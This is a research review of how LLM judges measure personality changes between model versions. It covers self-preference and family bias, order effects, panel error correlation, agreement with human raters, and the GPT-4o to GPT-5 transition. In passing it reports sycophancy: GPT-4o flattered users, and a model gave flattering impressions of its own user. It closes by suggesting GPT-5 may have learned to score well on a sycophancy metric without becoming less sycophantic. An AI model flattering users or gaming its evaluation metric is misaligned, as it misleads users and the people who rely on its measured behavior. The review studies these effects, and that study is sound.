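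Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave the same answer. Opus ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself above fewer rivals than Opus did (89.5%), but it was more biased because it ranked its own answers 2.94 places higher. All eight judges favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average.

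Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem with model families in *Who Judges Matters*. They used four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), and no judge scored its own responses. For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared responses from all six pairs of families, in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments.

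Each comparison has one point to give out. Let $P(j,c)$ be the average share of that point that judge family $j$ gives to candidate family $c$. The obvious way to measure family preference is row-wise, comparing a judge's support for its own family $f$ with its support for the other three:

$$\text{row}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c)$$

The column-wise measure keeps the candidate family fixed and compares judges instead:

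$$\text{column}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses an average of 0.620. A judge's four averages add up to 2, so it gave the other families (2 − 0.620)/3 = 0.460 on average, and the row-wise score is 0.620 − 0.460 = 0.160. But the other three judges also scored Qwen's responses above the 0.5 mean, at 0.544, so the column-wise score is only 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076.

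The Yi judge favored Yi's responses by the column-wise measure but not by the row-wise one. It gave them 0.497, while the other judges gave them only 0.421, so its column-wise score is 0.076, the same as Qwen's. Its row-wise score is −0.004 because it gave other models' responses 0.501.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Row-wise | Column-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
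| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

Since the four averages add up to 2, the row-wise score always equals $\frac{4}{3}(P(f,f) - 0.5)$. It is the judge's win rate for its own family on another scale, and it does not depend on the other judges' verdicts. The row-wise scores correlated at 0.95 with the families' overall strength.

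Both measures average 0.067 over the four families, meaning that judges gave their own family about 6.7 percentage points of extra support (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). This overall finding therefore doesn't depend on which measure is used.

A family's positive column-wise score may partly reflect bias in the other judges. If the Llama, Gemma and Yi judges each favored their own family, they would undervalue Qwen's responses, and a neutral Qwen judge would look slightly biased. The measure also treats the other judges as the standard of quality. Awuni and colleagues checked this by adding human verdicts on 248 response pairs to a regression, and the estimated family preference hardly changed. However, the human verdicts were noisy, with two annotators agreeing on only 266 of the 400 pairs they labeled, so small differences in quality could have gone unnoticed.

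The judges also named a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the two responses swapped places. Random variation alone can't explain a rate that high. If a judge picks a given response with probability $p$ in either order, its two verdicts will differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%. The Gemma judge's verdict changed in 78.8% of cases, as one would expect from a judge that picked the first response about 88% of the time.

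Awuni and colleagues counted such cases as ties, which also discards any family preference in them. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the extra support was 21.1 points instead of 6.7. This suggests that order effects can hide family preference, but the higher figure isn't a better estimate, because the more consistent judges contributed more of those pairs.

### Familiar text

One possible explanation for family preference is that judges favor text to which they assign high probability. Awuni and colleagues recorded the probability each judge assigned to the tokens in the first 400 characters of every response. The average log-probability was −0.69 for responses from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, equivalent to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%.

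When the researchers added this familiarity to their regression, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. A response from the judge's family had about 35% higher odds of winning than a comparable one from another family before the adjustment, and about 12% higher odds after it.

That doesn't mean familiarity causes 61% of family preference. A developer may train all its models on similar examples of good answers, which would make their responses both more predictable to the judge and closer to its standards. Separating these explanations would require varying how predictable a response is without changing its quality, which Awuni and colleagues didn't do.

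Judges seem to favor their own model family even when they aren't told who wrote a response. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names, the average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Something in the text must account for most of the preference, although it could be the reasoning or choice of content as well as familiar wording.

### Why studies disagree

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings as the standard of quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored one another's responses on six dimensions, such as helpfulness and completeness. Three trained raters scored the same responses. In simplified form, the researchers' regression is

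$$\text{judge's score} = \alpha_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own response}] + \lambda_j\,[\text{same family}]$$

where $S$ is the average human score and each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. The last bracket covers only other models from the judge's family. The term $\alpha_j$ allows for strict and lenient judges, and $\beta_j$ for how closely a judge follows the human scores. Self-preference is $\gamma_j$, the number of points a judge adds to its own response compared with an equally good one from another family.

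GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favored their own responses after this control. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B scored its own responses too low, mainly on faithfulness to a source text. The effects were small, comparable to a gap of 0.02 on a scale where most averages were between 0.90 and 1. The human ratings were noisy, and noise in $S$ can make some real differences in quality look like bias. However, the results were similar when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from judges in other families.

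Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Each of ten models repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from the same list of 200 pre-written sentences. The models then scored these selections, which contained no model-written text, from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

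Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. After controlling for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, Chae and colleagues found a self-preference of 0.181 points with all ten judges included. The estimate fell to 0.003 when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores.

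The two studies can be reconciled if self-preference depends on wording, because it should then disappear when all the wording comes from the same list. Chae and colleagues see their result as evidence against familiarity as the explanation, because each model had recognizable habits of selection and should have found its own choices the most familiar. But this is familiarity with a combination of ideas, whereas Awuni and colleagues measured familiarity with wording, which the story task held constant.

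Individual judges can also be biased even when the average bias is near zero. Chae and colleagues let self-preference vary by judge in their analysis. Its average across all ten judges was not significant, but its standard deviation between judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the dimension scored. Some judges may therefore have favored their own selections while others marked them down. Spiliopoulou and colleagues reported biases for each judge and found them in both directions.

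The same judge can favor its own model family in one study and disfavor it in another. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% below the other judges' average on one set of prompts, but it favored itself in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' study. The large Qwen judge in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was 2.8 points less favorable to a smaller Qwen model than the other judges, whereas Awuni and colleagues' Qwen judge was 7.6 points more favorable to its family. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent family advantage with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges. Researchers therefore can't measure a judge's bias once and subtract it from every later comparison.

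In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told each judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The label made a difference of 0.43 points, whether or not it was true, while the real source made no significant difference. Ansari and colleagues found only a small effect of names, possibly because "GPT-5.6 Sol" is a less direct cue than "your own" and their judges could compare eight answers side by side. A model may not know its own name. A judge comparing versions should see neither kind of label.

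### When both versions belong to the judge's family

If a Claude judge rates warmth from 1 to 10 and adds half a point to every Claude response, the difference between two Claude versions stays the same unless one version already scores near the top of the scale. An equal bonus for both responses also cancels out in a pairwise comparison. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) notes that family bias is measurable only on pairs where exactly one response comes from the judge's family.

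A judge's bonus for its own family doesn't fully cancel out when researchers compare each version with a reference model from another family. Suppose an unbiased judge would find the older version warmer than the reference on 50% of prompts and the newer version warmer on 90%, a gap of 40 points. A bonus that doubles each version's odds raises these figures to 66.7% and 94.7%, which shrinks the gap to 28 points. Comparing the two versions directly avoids this.

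The bonus may also be larger for one version, especially if that version is the judge. Ansari and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the size of this difference. Their eight models formed four same-family pairs, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this figure mixes a judge's preference for its own answer with its preference for its sibling's, but the two can be roughly separated by using both of the study's averages.

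Let $x$ be the average bonus a judge gives its own answer and $y$ the average bonus it gives its sibling's, both relative to judges from other families. The family average is $(x+y)/2 = 1.27$. The self-preference figure compares a judge with seven others, one of which is its sibling, so $x - y/7 = 1.22$. Solving these gives $x \approx 1.4$ and $y \approx 1.2$.

Most of the bonus would therefore cancel in a comparison between siblings, leaving the judge's own answer ahead by about 0.2 places. That figure is an average over four pairs that mostly differ in size or tier, so the advantage could be larger for a particular pair of versions.

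The direction of a result can also help show whether self-preference explains it. When Mythos 5 judged its successor, self-preference could have contributed to the newer model's worse score for warmth, but it would have made the newer model's better score for supporting users' autonomy less likely.

A judge model may favor one of two versions even if it is neither of them. If judges favor familiar text, an older judge may prefer the older version because that version's wording is more predictable to it. Researchers can test whether the wording is more predictable by comparing the average log-probability the judge assigns to each version's responses, if its token probabilities are available.

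Family names are also an imperfect guide to familiarity. A Claude judge might favor Kimi K3 over Kimi K2.6, although neither is a Claude model, because K3's texts are easily mistaken for Claude's.

### From "better" to "more formal"

There is no obvious reason why a judge that favors its own family's responses would rate them as more formal. The bias might affect ratings of flattering traits such as "more factually correct", but this needs testing.

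Findeis and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge Gemini models, then tested for family bias by having Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the same 4,971 comparisons against GPT-4o on the same 40 traits. Any two judges will differ somewhat, so the researchers used the judges' differences on the three ChatGPT models, which belong to neither judge's family, as a baseline.

For "more polite", the Gemini judge's strength minus the Claude judge's averaged 0.40 for the Gemini models, 0.12 for the Claude models and 0.30 for the ChatGPT models. The Gemini judge was therefore more inclined than the Claude judge to rate these models as more polite than GPT-4o. Compared with the ChatGPT baseline, the gap was 0.10 higher for the Gemini models and 0.18 lower for the Claude models, as would be expected if each judge favored its own family.

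Averaged over all 40 traits, these differences were in the same direction but tiny, at 0.025 for Gemini and 0.016 for Claude. Individual traits shifted more, in both directions, and the average absolute shift was 0.11 for Gemini and 0.07 for Claude.

The largest shift, 0.54, was for "provides conclusions without full reasoning", but it probably has little to do with favoritism. The Gemini judge's strengths for this trait were within 0.05 of zero for all ten models, while the Claude judge's ranged from −0.46 to 0.58. Most likely the Gemini judge hardly ever judged the trait to apply. Findeis and colleagues say they can't tell whether a judge prefers its own family or interprets a trait in a way that suits that family's style.

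Their figures also show how the choice of judge affects the change from one version to the next. This table gives the change in strength, relative to GPT-4o, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro:

| Trait | Gemini judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|
| more verbose | −0.36 | −0.32 |
| compliments the user's question | −0.58 | −0.44 |
| friendlier tone | −0.58 | −0.30 |
| more polite | −0.65 | −0.20 |
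| more confident statements | −0.16 | +0.32 |

The judges' results nearly match on verbosity and roughly match on compliments. Both judges rated the newer version less polite, but the drop was more than three times as large in the Gemini judge's scores. Their confidence scores moved in opposite directions.

Family preference is unlikely to be the main reason the judges disagreed about the two Gemini versions, because a uniform bonus for Gemini models would largely cancel when the versions are compared. The judges also disagreed about how confident GPT models sounded, though neither judge belongs to that family. From GPT-5-Chat to GPT-5.1-Chat, the strength score for confident statements fell by 0.25 with the Gemini judge and rose by 0.62 with the Claude judge. One judge might rate a curt answer as confident because it doesn't hedge, while another might rate it as less confident because it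 asserts less.

The two judges agreed more on how the models compare. For a typical trait, their rankings of the ten models had a correlation of 0.83, compared with about 0.93 for repeated samples of one judge's verdicts. When both judges found a significant difference from GPT-4o, they agreed on its direction 95.5% of the time. But for a vague trait such as confidence, a single judge is not enough to establish even whether a new version shows more or less of it than the old one.

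### Using judges from several families

The best check is to apply the column-wise idea to versions by having judges from several model families, including some outside the developer's, compare the same response pairs. If a Gemini judge gives the newer of two Gemini versions a strength of 0.40 for "warmer" and judges from three other families give it an average of 0.20, the Gemini judge favors the newer version by 0.20 more than the other judges do on average.

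To find out whether this excess is due to family, the same judges can compare two versions from an unrelated developer that differ about as much in warmth. If the Gemini judge is again 0.20 above the others, it probably just interprets "warmer" more broadly. If it agrees with them, something about Gemini's responses is affecting its verdicts. Repeating the comparison with several pairs helps, since one could be unusual.

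A panel's average or majority verdict depends on which judges are on it, so reporting only that verdict can be misleading. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, a panel in which one judge came from the same model family as one of the candidates reached a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

A larger panel also helps less than its size suggests if its members make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

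$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine if their errors are unrelated, and as one if their errors are identical. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

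When the nine judges picked the better of two responses, a task closer to trait judgments, they were worth 1.99 independent judges. Choosing judges from different families didn't solve the problem of correlated errors. A panel with only the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 on the sentence task. Errors were only slightly more correlated within families than between them, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families.

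Agreement among such judges is weaker evidence than it seems. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they disagreed with the human majority 9.1% of the time. If their errors were independent, this would almost never happen. The rate could be different for traits, which often have no right answer, but nine judges agreeing that a new version is warmer should still count for much less than nine independent opinions.

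Zhang and colleagues trained a correction that moves each judge's scores toward the panel's consensus. This raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81, so the consensus contained useful information. But they warn that if most judges share a bias, the consensus will contain it too.

A mixed panel is therefore better at reducing family preference than at reducing shared errors. If one of four judges adds 0.20 to a version's warmth score because it belongs to the same family, the average rises by 0.05. But if all four mistake longer answers for warmer ones and add 0.20 each, the average rises by 0.20. The judges' agreement would then make the error look like a reliable finding, and only evidence from outside the panel, such as word counts or human verdicts, could expose it.

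## Agreement between model judges and people on traits

Many studies have compared model judges with people on which of two responses is better, but few have compared them on traits. Findeis and colleagues knew of no earlier test of whether a model can label personality traits as people would, so they ran one.

Two of the researchers rated 101 response pairs from Chatbot Arena on ten traits without seeing the models' verdicts. For each trait, they decided whether it applied to the pair and, if it did, which response showed more of it. Relevance agreement is how often a person and a model judge agree on whether a trait applies. Choice agreement is how often they pick the same response when both think the trait applies.

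GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the people on 92% of choices, averaged over the ten traits, but on only 79% of relevance decisions. In the table, the first column compares the two people with each other, and the others compare a judge with the people's combined labels:

| Trait | Two people, choice | GPT-4.1-mini, choice | GPT-4.1-mini, relevance | Gemini 2.5 Flash, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuses to answer | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
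| ends with a follow-up question | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| more polite | 100% | 100% | 74% | 87% |
| more verbose | 89% | 96% | 76% | 95% |
| more structured formatting | 92% | 92% | 81% | 89% |
| more confident statements | 67% | 85% | 62% | 84% |
| more factually correct | 90% | 82% | 76% | 64% |
| follows the requested format more strictly | 50% | 75% | 61% | 67% |
| average of all ten traits | 88% | 92% | 79% | 88% |

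GPT-4.1-mini did best on refusals and worst on following the requested format. Some of the perfect scores are based on three or fewer pairs. For rare traits, high agreement on relevance may also be mostly due to chance.

The 92% somewhat overstates agreement. When the two people picked opposite responses, the combined label counted the trait as not relevant, so the most disputed pairs were left out of the choice figures. GPT-4.1-mini also judged each pair several times, and its choice counted only if it was the same every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each pair once, as it did for most of the toolkit's trait scores, and reached 88% agreement on choice and 80% on relevance.

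If the people are right and the judge's mistakes are random, 88% accuracy reduces a strength score by about a quarter. At 64%, Gemini's accuracy on factual correctness, a true strength of 0.50 would be measured as 0.14.

Disagreement about relevance can distort the strength score even if every choice is right. Suppose a newer version is more concise on 90% of the pairs where conciseness applies. If people think it applies to 60% of all pairs, the strength is 0.48, but if the judge thinks it applies to 30%, the strength is 0.24. Something like this may happen in practice, because Gemini's single votes matched people's choices 95% of the time for both "more verbose" and "more concise", but its relevance agreement was 82% for "more verbose" and only 59% for "more concise". The two people agreed with each other about relevance 68% of the time for both traits.

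### Deliberately strong traits

Other studies report higher agreement, but on easier material. In *PERSONA* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini and three experts rated 200 responses for ten personality traits, such as extraversion and its opposite. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.91. The researchers had steered the model toward or away from each trait by different amounts, so many of the differences were probably large. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used 30 pairs of texts in which the judge had scored one text below 20 for "evil" and the other above 70. One person agreed with the judge on 28 pairs and another on 29. Two successive versions of a model may differ by much less than these texts did, so a judge that does well on these tests might still miss the differences between versions.

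People can recognize warmth in a short text. In *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025), three models wrote messages meant to come from warm or cold, competent or incompetent users. Four annotators then compared 81 pairs per model for warmth and another 81 for competence. Their choices matched the intended trait with a kappa of 0.75 for warmth and 0.60 for competence.

The same study suggests that a model should judge warmth from outside the conversation. When Llama-3.1 8B was asked to describe the author of a message, it identified the intended warmth 81% of the time. When the message came from its own user, who then asked for its impression of "me", it was right only 52% of the time, because it tended to give flattering answers.

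*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) compared GPT-4o's scores with those of three annotators on emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations. Agreement was strongest for empathy and respectful tone and weaker for fine-grained ethical judgments, on which the annotators also agreed less with one another.

### Agreeing on traits but not on the better response

A judge may recognize the same traits as a person and still prefer a different response. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates perception, or how a judge compares two responses on attributes such as warmth or detail, from prioritization, or how much each attribute counts toward its overall choice. Its 21 model judges compared 50,013 response pairs on 87 attributes. Two judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they preferred the same response and on 85.9% when they preferred different ones. These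 figures exclude two judges with severe position bias and any attribute verdict that changed with the order of the responses.

Seven people then judged 23 of the pairs, including 21 on which the models had disagreed about the better response. They also compared the responses in each pair on two or three attributes, making 55 attribute comparisons in all. On the 21 disputed pairs, two people agreed on the better response 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time. The majority of people and the majority of models gave the same answer on 54 of the 55 attribute comparisons, but they chose the same better response on only 13 of the 22 pairs where a majority of people preferred one response.

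In one of these pairs, a user wanted to tell a partner company that the user's team would draft the contract. One response was a long, courteous letter and the other a brisk note. All seven people judged the letter warmer and the note more direct. Of the 21 models, 18 judged the letter warmer and 17 judged the note more direct, and the rest gave inconsistent answers. Yet people preferred the note by 4 to 3, while the models preferred the letter by 15 to 6.

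One vote would have changed the human majority, and the letter was cut off in the source data, which may have lost it votes. The split is clearer in another pair, where a user mentioned a plan to see *Batman Begins*. One response recited facts about the film, and the other hoped the user would enjoy it. All seven people and all 16 models with a consistent view found the second response warmer. People preferred it by 5 to 1, but the models preferred the facts by 12 to 9.

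The models and the people differed on only one attribute, humor. Someone had asked academics about their hobbies, and one answer was "Climbing, pottery, knitting, alcohol. Not necessarily in that order." Fifteen models judged it funnier than the alternative and none disagreed, but the people split 3 to 3.

The 54 out of 55 result probably overstates how well judges would do on two similar versions. The researchers showed people attributes on which the models were nearly unanimous, so most of the differences were clear. Still, the results are a good reason to ask a judge which response is warmer instead of which is better, because the answer to the second question also depends on the judge's priorities, which users may not share.

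Cao and colleagues estimated those priorities by predicting each judge's preferences from its attribute verdicts. The weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. Replacing a judge's weights with ones fitted to reference labels, many of them human preferences, raised its agreement with such labels on new pairs from 66.5% to 72.0% on average. Most of the disagreement remained, so different priorities explain only part of it. The reference labels may also be inconsistent, and a simple weighted sum may not capture how people choose.

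### Coding answers for a particular user

Itzhak and colleagues tested their model judges against six graduate students, who compared coding answers from the point of view of a beginner or an advanced developer. There were only 32 comparisons, most of them rated by two students. At most ten used prompts rewritten to suit the user, and the rest used the original benchmark prompts. The table gives the average kappa for overall preference:

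| Raters compared | Original prompts | Personalized prompts |
|---|---|---|
| two people | 0.80 | −0.17 |
| a person and a model judge | 0.78 | −0.06 |
| two model judges | 0.81 | 1.00 |

On the original prompts, the judges agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. On the personalized prompts, agreement between people also collapsed, so the −0.06 doesn't show that the judges were at fault. The students found the task exhausting and sometimes skimmed the longer answers. They also had to judge answers against technical preferences that they didn't share or fully understand. Itzhak and colleagues consider these results inconclusive, which seems right with so few comparisons.

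The perfect agreement between the model judges is not reassuring, because the researchers had selected comparisons on which at least two of three judges agreed, which made high agreement more likely. A researcher who looked only at the judges' agreement would have concluded that the personalized comparisons were the easy ones.

The students also rated seven separate dimensions. On the original prompts, people and judges agreed most on which answer's tone and style suited the user (kappa 0.75). They agreed much less on clarity (0.30) and hardly at all on anthropomorphism, or how humanlike an answer seemed (0.03). Across all seven dimensions, they gave the same verdict 58.6% of the time, or 79.2% when neither called a tie. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether the answers differed at all, as it was in the study by Findeis and colleagues.

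### How missing ties inflate a distance

In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), people called ties more often than model judges did. One model played a customer with an assigned personality while another helped it book a hotel or restaurant. Two human annotators read each of 175 pairs of dialogues and decided which assistant the customer would find more satisfying. They answered "about the same" in 22% of their ratings. The two model judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, called ties on 0.6% and 7.4% of the pairs, respectively.

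People and judges agreed 59.0% of the time with ties included and 76.3% without them. The two people agreed with each other less often, at 47.4% and 65.1%. A judge that rarely rates two assistants as equally satisfying may well also rate one response as warmer when people would notice no difference, although satisfaction isn't itself a trait.

Suppose people compare 500 response pairs from two versions. They find the newer version warmer on 100, the older one warmer on 50, and no difference on 350. A judge agrees with them on the first 150 but always picks a side on the rest:

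| What happens to the 350 ties | Newer warmer | Older warmer | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| they stay ties | 100 | 50 | 0.10 |
| the judge splits them evenly | 275 | 225 | 0.10 |
| 70% go to the newer version | 345 | 155 | 0.38 |
| 60% go to the older version | 240 | 260 | −0.04 |

If the judge splits the ties evenly, the strength of the apparent change in warmth stays the same on average. If it favors the newer version in ties, perhaps because that version's responses are slightly longer, the apparent change nearly quadruples. If it favors the older version, it can hide a real change or reverse its sign. In all three cases, the judge finds a difference on every prompt, while people find one on 30% of them.

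Ties that a judge splits evenly between two versions still inflate a persona distance that averages the absolute values of strengths. Suppose the versions are identical and the judge compares them on 500 prompts. If it picks a side at random on a fifth of the prompts, the average distance is about 0.016. If it does so on every prompt, the average is about 0.036.

A small but consistent lean may be a real difference that people are too inattentive to notice, and a developer might want to know about it. But a user who says the model's character has changed means differences a person can notice, so a judge used to measure those differences should have an "about the same" option. Having people judge a sample of the same pairs would show whether the judge chooses that option often enough.

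### How far human disagreement limits agreement

Across these studies, model judges and people agree most on traits that readers can point to in the text, such as refusals, closing questions, length and formatting. They also agree well on warmth and directness when the difference is large. They agree less on confidence, dry humor, ethical judgment and how humanlike an answer seems, perhaps because people mean different things by these terms.

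Model judges also have trouble recognizing traits that consist mostly of not doing something. In the booking dialogues, the judges picked the customer's three most evident traits from a list of ten and rated how visible each was, with 0 for any trait they didn't pick. Customers instructed to be extraverted scored 4.9 out of 5 for extraversion, but introverted ones scored 1.0 for introversion and customers closed to new experiences only 0.1 for that trait. The introverted and closed customers wrote seven or eight words per turn, while the others averaged 12 to 37, and the judges tended to mistake these quiet customers for emotionally stable or agreeable ones. A model version that has stopped complimenting its users could be equally hard to recognize from its responses alone, but comparing it with the older version or counting compliments should show the change.

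When people disagree with one another, no judge can agree with all of them. Suppose a share $q$ of people picks the majority side on every response pair. Two random people then agree with probability $h = q^2 + (1-q)^2$, while a judge that always gives the majority view agrees with a random person with probability $q$. Solving for $q$ gives the highest agreement any judge could reach:

$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2h - 1}}{2}$$

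Without ties, the two people in the dialogue study agreed 65.1% of the time, so an ideal judge could match a single person at most about 77% of the time, or less if some pairs are harder than others. The model judges reached 76.3%. The 65.1% and 76.3% figures come from slightly different sets of ratings, but they suggest that these judges had little room to improve. The formula also shows that a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it stays close to the majority view, which individuals often depart from.

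Given this limit, two of the weak traits in Feedback Forensics seem to be weak for different reasons. On "more confident statements", the two people agreed with each other 67% of the time, which caps a judge at about 79%. Gemini, with several votes, agreed with one person 61% of the time and with the other 88%. A better judge might help little here because people don't seem to share one idea of what sounds confident. On "more factually correct", the people agreed 90% of the time, so a judge could reach about 95%. Gemini's single votes reached 64%, so the judge was the weak point, and a stronger one might solve the problem. With several votes, GPT-5-mini reached 96%, compared with 78% for Gemini under the same rule.

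The gap between people and judges was even larger for the two small judges in Tiwari's study. The nine human raters had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97, but each judge's correlation with their average rating was only about 0.3, although both judges nearly always repeated their own scores exactly. These were quality ratings of a very weak model's answers, so the numbers may not carry over to traits. Still, a judge's low agreement with people can't be attributed to subjectivity without checking how well people agree with each other.

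### Embedding and stylometric distances

None of the studies of embedding or stylometric distance discussed so far tested their distances against people's ratings of how similar two responses sound.

In a fairly simple test, people could read three responses to the same prompt and decide which of the last two sounds more like the first. The researcher would then check how often the response they chose is also the one with the smaller distance from the first. Using responses that give the same advice would help, because otherwise people may judge similarity by content instead of manner.

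Human disagreement limits agreement here too. If two people agreed on 80% of the triples, no distance could match a single person on more than about 89% of them. A distance that matched on 85% would then be close to the best possible, while one that matched on 55% would be little better than chance, even if it separated the two versions with a tiny p-value.

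## The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 as scored and as people saw it

User testimony, blinded human ratings and automatic scores are all available for OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5, so they can be checked against each other.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and removed the older models from ChatGPT. Within hours, users complained that the new model was cold or robotic. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said subscribers could keep GPT-4o. According to OpenAI (2026), some had said they needed time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported renewed protests. By then, 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure doesn't show how many people noticed the change, because free users could no longer choose it.

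### What users said

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) collected 150 posts from August 8 and 9, 2025, more than 90% of them from X, and sorted them into six categories. Expressions of attachment, such as calling GPT-4o a trusted partner, appeared in 58 of 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of 76 English ones (38%). Only six posts were mainly about performance. One Japanese user wrote that the previous model had felt warmer, "like a friend of my heart".

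Naito searched for terms such as "4o", so the posts show how people who cared about the model described losing it, but not how common the feeling was. The coding is also less reliable than the reported kappa of 0.82 suggests. Naito and a GPT-5 model coded the posts separately and disagreed on 27 of the 150, so their raw agreement was 82%. Kappa must be lower than that because it corrects for chance agreement. If both coders used the categories about as often as the final coding did, kappa was about 0.70.

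Some early complaints may have been about a fault in how GPT-5 switched between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, with smaller models taking over once a user reaches a usage limit. In a post reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Altman said the router had broken for part of launch day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result.

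Not all users were comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o, either. VentureBeat, a technology news site, quoted a Reddit user who had lost an "only friend" in GPT-4.5 and now got a single dry sentence instead of a cheerful paragraph.

### Ratings by people who did not know the version

Raters in a blinded test don't know which model wrote which response, so their feelings about the forced switch to GPT-5 can't affect their ratings. Surge AI, a company that provides human evaluations and training data to AI developers, ran and paid for such a test. Its 490 paid evaluators held 850 conversations on subjects such as sensitive life advice, venting and small talk. They wrote their own prompts and saw both models' responses under randomly assigned labels. They rated each model on 13 criteria, including tone, length and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), and said which response they preferred.

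Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and the other 9% were ties. Surge AI calls this a slight preference in one place and a clear one in another. To see whether it could be chance, one can divide the difference in wins by its standard error. Treating the conversations as independent, with about 408 wins for GPT-4o and 366 for GPT-5, this gives

$$z = \frac{408 - 366}{\sqrt{408 + 366}} \approx 1.5$$

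If evaluators had no overall preference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in eight. The evidence is probably a little weaker than that, because evaluators averaged 1.7 conversations each and one person's tastes carry over between conversations. But the result doesn't show that the models were equally popular. GPT-4o's lead corresponds to a strength of 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.11.

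The difference in traits was much clearer. Evaluators marked sycophancy as a problem in 9% of GPT-4o's responses and 2% of GPT-5's (z ≈ 6). GPT-4o's responses were more casual and used more emojis, while GPT-5's sounded like a polite professional. GPT-5 was better at following up, but it usually used the same formula, offering to do another task "if you like". Evaluators flagged more than half of each model's responses as robotic, though fewer of GPT-4o's. This supports the complaint that GPT-5 was more robotic, but GPT-4o also often sounded robotic to people who didn't know which model they were reading.

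Evaluators disagreed about which model's manner was better. One felt that GPT-4o had sensed the vulnerability in a prompt and answered like a friend. Another, who had written about social anxiety, considered GPT-4o's praise for bravery "not needed". The sycophancy figures include only flattery that an evaluator considered a problem, so they leave out any that people enjoyed.

Evaluators might still have recognized GPT-4o by its emojis. An anonymous developer who built a public blind-voting site tried to prevent this by telling both models to give short answers without formatting. According to VentureBeat, a slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5, but this is weak evidence because people chose whether to post. The instruction also removed differences in length and formatting, which may have been part of what users were complaining about. If a persona is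 distinctive enough, people who know it can't be fully blinded unless the persona is changed.

### Three measures of sycophancy

OpenAI calculated its own sycophancy score from the models' responses to a fixed set of messages resembling real ChatGPT traffic. It had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so the improvement might be partly due to GPT-5 learning to score well rather than becoming less sycophantic.

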